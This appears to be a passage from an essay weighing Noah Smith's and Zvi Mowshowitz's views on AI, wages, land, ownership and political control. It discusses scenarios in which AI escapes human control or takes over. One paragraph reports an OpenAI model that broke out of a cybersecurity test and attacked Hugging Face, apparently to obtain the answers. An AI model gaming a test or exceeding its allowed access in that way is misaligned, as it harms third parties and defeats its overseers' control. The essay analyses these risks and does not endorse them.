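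| | Goods and services AI can make cheaply | Goods limited by land and energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $12,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| AI cuts the cost of the first group by 99 per cent | $120 | $8,000 | $8,120 |
| Land and energy also triple in price | $120 | $24,000 | $24,120 |

This person works 2,000 hours a year and needs to earn $10 an hour today. In the second row, they could buy the same things on about $4 an hour, so a wage cut of more than half would leave them no worse off. In the third row, they would need about $12 an hour, even though nearly everything AI makes has become almost free.

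AI could also help with the second group. Better crops would need less land, and cheaper solar panels would provide more energy. Robots could cut the cost of building a house, but not the cost of the land.

Economic growth does less to help people afford things in fixed supply, such as land, because the price depends on what everyone else can pay. Suppose workers own no land or AI, and everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land. Workers' share of the land then equals their share of all income. If that share is Albrecht's 4.5 per cent rather than 60 per cent, they get only 4.5 per cent of the land, even if each of them earns $450,000 a year.

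## Whether people would keep ownership and political control

Tabarrok's case for high wages depends on people owning AI and spending the profits on other people's work. Smith also says, near the end of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that he is assuming people own AI and receive all its profits, and he warns that this might stop being true.

Smith's argument about wages would be weaker if people lost ownership of AI. In the rich society he imagines, customers pay $300 for a haircut because AI has made them rich. If AI systems kept the profits and spent them on more chips and power stations, output could still reach $10 million per person, but hairdressers would receive little of it.

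### Smith's three worries

Smith suggests three things for technologists to worry about instead of human obsolescence, the last of which is ownership. The first is inequality. He thinks AI could make people's skills less valuable while raising the return on owning things like chips and AI models, making a few owners richer than the robber barons of the Gilded Age.

This worry, which Mowshowitz dismissed, is politically serious because Smith relies on governments to limit AI or tax its owners. A quadrillion dollars in a society with $10 million of output per person is like $8.5 trillion in today's United States, which is more than the federal government collects in a year. Someone with that much money could strongly resist a tax.

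Smith's second worry is that the economy might adjust too slowly. Medical schools, for example, might shrink before human doctors are needed again. He points to the Rust Belt and the China Shock, the surge of Chinese imports that put many American factory workers out of work, as evidence that people and companies adapt more slowly than economic models predict.

Mowshowitz answered that if society couldn't afford to retrain doctors, AI would go on treating patients for longer. He seems to be right about this example, because patients without human doctors would pay more for AI ones, which would keep compute in medicine while people trained as doctors. His answer works less well for the Rust Belt. The United States could have afforded to compensate its factory workers, but many were still worse off years later.

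Smith's third worry is that AI systems will insist on owning the chips and data centres they run on, and will get their way. Mowshowitz agreed that this was "a big deal". He called Smith's wording "the most economist way I have yet heard" of admitting that AI would soon control the future and own everything. Smith had admitted less, writing only that people might stop owning AI. But he gave the possibility three sentences at the end of a long post, and most of the post would no longer apply if it happened.

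### Why ownership might not last

Mowshowitz put his own argument against lasting human ownership into one sentence. He wrote that trying to own those who produce is bad for efficiency, as every economist knows, and is not stable unless the law requires it. He thought this would be true even if AI were no smarter than people, alignment went well (so that AI had the aims its makers intended) and nobody had moral objections. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

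1. In Smith's future, AI does most of the economy's productive work.
2. Workers who belong to someone else produce less than free ones, because they gain little from working well and their owners have to pay for supervision.
3. An AI that kept some of its earnings and made its own decisions would therefore produce more than one under close control.
4. Companies and countries that gave AI this freedom would outcompete those that didn't.
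5. Human ownership would survive only where the law enforced it, and competition would put pressure on the law too.

The second step is based on experience with people. Slaves had aims of their own, which is why their owners needed overseers. The step applies to AI only if AI also has aims that conflict with its owner's. An AI whose only aim is to do its assigned work doesn't need a share of the profits as an incentive, and good alignment might produce such an AI. Slavery also lasted for centuries where governments upheld it, so human ownership of AI could last a long time if people still made the laws.

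The fourth step could happen even if AI doesn't want anything. Suppose two trading companies use the same AI. One has a manager approve every deal and makes 10 deals a day. The other lets the AI trade on its own and makes 1,000. Even if the manager's checks double the value of each deal, the second company earns 50 times as much. The first company will probably stop checking or go out of business.

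In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to countries, companies and individuals. He writes that competition may force them to deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or lose to those who do. People can hand over decisions without giving up ownership. The trading company's shareholders, for example, still collect the profits. But owners who can't follow what their AI is doing may not notice if the profits start going elsewhere.

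People could also lose ownership slowly and legally. Seth Benzell, who interviewed Smith for the podcast episode *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, apparently in early 2026, pointed out that AIs can live forever. If the law let them own assets and they were patient enough, they could eventually own everything. If AIs started with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 per cent a year while people's grew by 15 per cent, they would own half of everything after about 108 years. People would be far richer than today, but they could afford a shrinking share of anything in fixed supply, such as land.

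Benzell suggested a 50-year limit on how long an AI could exist, and Smith said he would have to think about it. Smith proposed giving AIs non-voting stock, which would keep them from running companies as shareholders but would not stop their wealth from growing.

### Could AI remain a tool?

Much of Mowshowitz's argument fails if AI never becomes an economic agent. One reader of Smith's post wrote that AI is a tool that producers own, not a producer itself. If that remains true, people can own very productive AI and keep the revenue, as they do with a power station or any other machine, and the remaining problem is which people own it.

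Mowshowitz calls this the "mere tool" assumption. In *AI #107*, from March 2025, he discussed an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants to keep AI a tool through caps on compute, stricter liability and safety standards. Mowshowitz thought people should clearly choose this if they could, but doubted they would be able to. It would take international agreement, which he called a tough ask, though he knew of no path to human survival that required less.

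Smith had suggested something similar in 2024, when he proposed regulating companies that turn AI models into agents, which act on their own. Mowshowitz objected in *AI #64* that this would not work unless the law also restricted who could use the models and how.

AI companies have built agents anyway, and the behavior of one gave Mowshowitz some evidence. In *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he discussed an OpenAI model that had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, apparently to get the answers. He thought the important failure was that the AI had tried this at all, which a power station would not do. The incident shows that AI can pursue a goal in ways its owner would never approve. But it is only weak evidence about whether AI will want to own things, because the model was after a test score,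 not property or profits.

### Would people keep political power?

Smith wrote in 2024 that he did not expect a few owners of AI to end up with everything while everyone else starved, because "societies seem not to allow this". He could imagine AI owners overthrowing governments with robot armies, but thought it unlikely.

Societies may allow it when the victims have little say in government, as in the Indian famine. Another reader of his post asked why people would keep most of their political power after their economic value fell dramatically. The reader imagined power moving slowly to AI or its owners as human voters and leaders came to look imprecise or wrong by comparison.

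People could lose ownership and political control even without a robot army. Governments today need people's work. They tax wages, they rely on soldiers and police to follow orders, and a general strike can bring a country to a halt. If AI did all of this work, a government would have much less to lose by ignoring its citizens. Pensioners keep their votes and incomes after they stop working, but they have always lived in countries that needed other people to work.

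Mowshowitz has similar doubts about democracy. In *AI #107* he discussed a paper by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier, who warn that advanced AI could either spread so widely that governments lose power or strengthen governments enough to make despotism possible. He thought they took the problem more seriously than most but still underestimated how much AI would call into question the reasons liberal democracy has worked.

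In *AI #64*, replying to the policy writer Dean Ball, Mowshowitz warned that lawmakers who let much more capable entities come into existence and only punish bad outcomes afterwards would one day find they were "no longer the sovereign". If he is right, this is a problem for Smith's taxes and limits on data centres, which need a government that can enforce them.

### The "economic normal" world

Mowshowitz thinks economists miss these problems because they assume that everything stays "economic normal", with AI automating existing tasks one by one while markets, property rights and peace continue. He criticized Korinek and Suh's model of wages for this, and he thought Smith made the same assumption. In his view, economists have often heard that "this time is different" and have seen the usual economic laws hold every time, so they presume the laws will hold again.

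Mowshowitz is right that a model that assumes ownership can't show that ownership will last. But it can't show that ownership will end either, and it may still be right about wages for as long as people own AI. His main objection to Smith, that cheap compute would pull wages down, relies on the same ordinary economics. He also conceded that economists are "essentially right" about the short term, when he too expected AI to raise wages and make people richer.

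### Jobs, income and control

Mowshowitz made another concession that matters more for the long run. He thought it reasonable to say that people might lose their jobs but could spend some of AI's wealth to make that acceptable, provided they remained in control of the future. The debate often merges three losses that can happen separately:

| | Jobs | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future Smith hoped for in 2024 | Kept | Kept, through wages | Kept |
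| Wages collapse and nobody shares the wealth | Kept or lost | Lost by most people | Kept by AI's owners |
| Governments share out AI's profits | Mostly lost | Kept, through payments | Kept |
| AI runs the world and looks after people | Mostly lost | Kept, at AI's discretion | Lost |

Comparative advantage is only about jobs and wages. Even if Smith were right about both, people could have well-paid jobs in an economy that AI steered. They would still be disempowered, meaning they would have lost the ability to steer the economy and government. People whose work nobody needs may also find it harder to keep power, and people without power can't stop whoever has it from ending their payments.

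### Where Smith and Mowshowitz stand now

Smith has changed his views on both jobs and control. In 2024 he thought good jobs for nearly everyone were "perhaps even likely". When the hosts of *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction* asked him to explain his optimism about employment, he said he was "pretty uncertain about that". He was still optimistic that society would use redistribution to give everyone a good life, but only if people kept control of what AI produces.

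If AI escaped that control, he said, people would be the pets of an alien superintelligence. He seemed to think a pleasant life as pets was the most likely result, though he could imagine much worse, including AI killing everyone and bringing the species back later. He thought it would be a mistake to let AIs own assets before they acted as if they wanted to. Once they did, refusing them might lead to a war that people would lose.

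Smith has written in a similar vein in his newsletter. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, Smith (2025) called what happens after people invent a superintelligence "utterly unknowable", at least at first blush, and compared the question to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. Two months later, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, Smith (2026) wrote that humanity's destiny was "(mostly) out of our hands".

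None of this reverses his 2024 judgement that a takeover was unlikely, because that judgement was about human owners of AI. But losing control to AI itself was the last of his worries then, and his optimism now depends on that not happening.

Mowshowitz has changed his view much less. He argued in 2024 that people would struggle to keep ownership even if alignment went well, and he made a broader version of this argument in the Cognitive Revolution interview. Davidad had cut his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from around 70 per cent to under 5 per cent because he thought newer training methods were working. Mowshowitz replied that his own estimate would be higher than 5 per cent even if alignment were perfectly solved, because AI would still be more efficient than people and its users would tell it to compete for resources and make decisions.

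In *AI #107*, Mowshowitz called temporary job disruption all but certain and treated permanent mass unemployment as a separate question. He expected the transition to be "painful and perilous", a much graver view than in his reply to Smith's worry about adjustment, although that reply concerned a society that AI had already made rich.

Mowshowitz also argued in 2026 that if a small group controls AI, it can keep some areas of life outside AI's control, but everyone else has to live with the group's decisions. If nobody is in charge, competition leads people to give AI control of more and more of civilisation until they can't keep up. He found every option terrifying. This makes Smith's worry about quadrillionaires look more serious than Mowshowitz allowed in 2024, since a large enough fortune is one way for a small group to get that kind of control.
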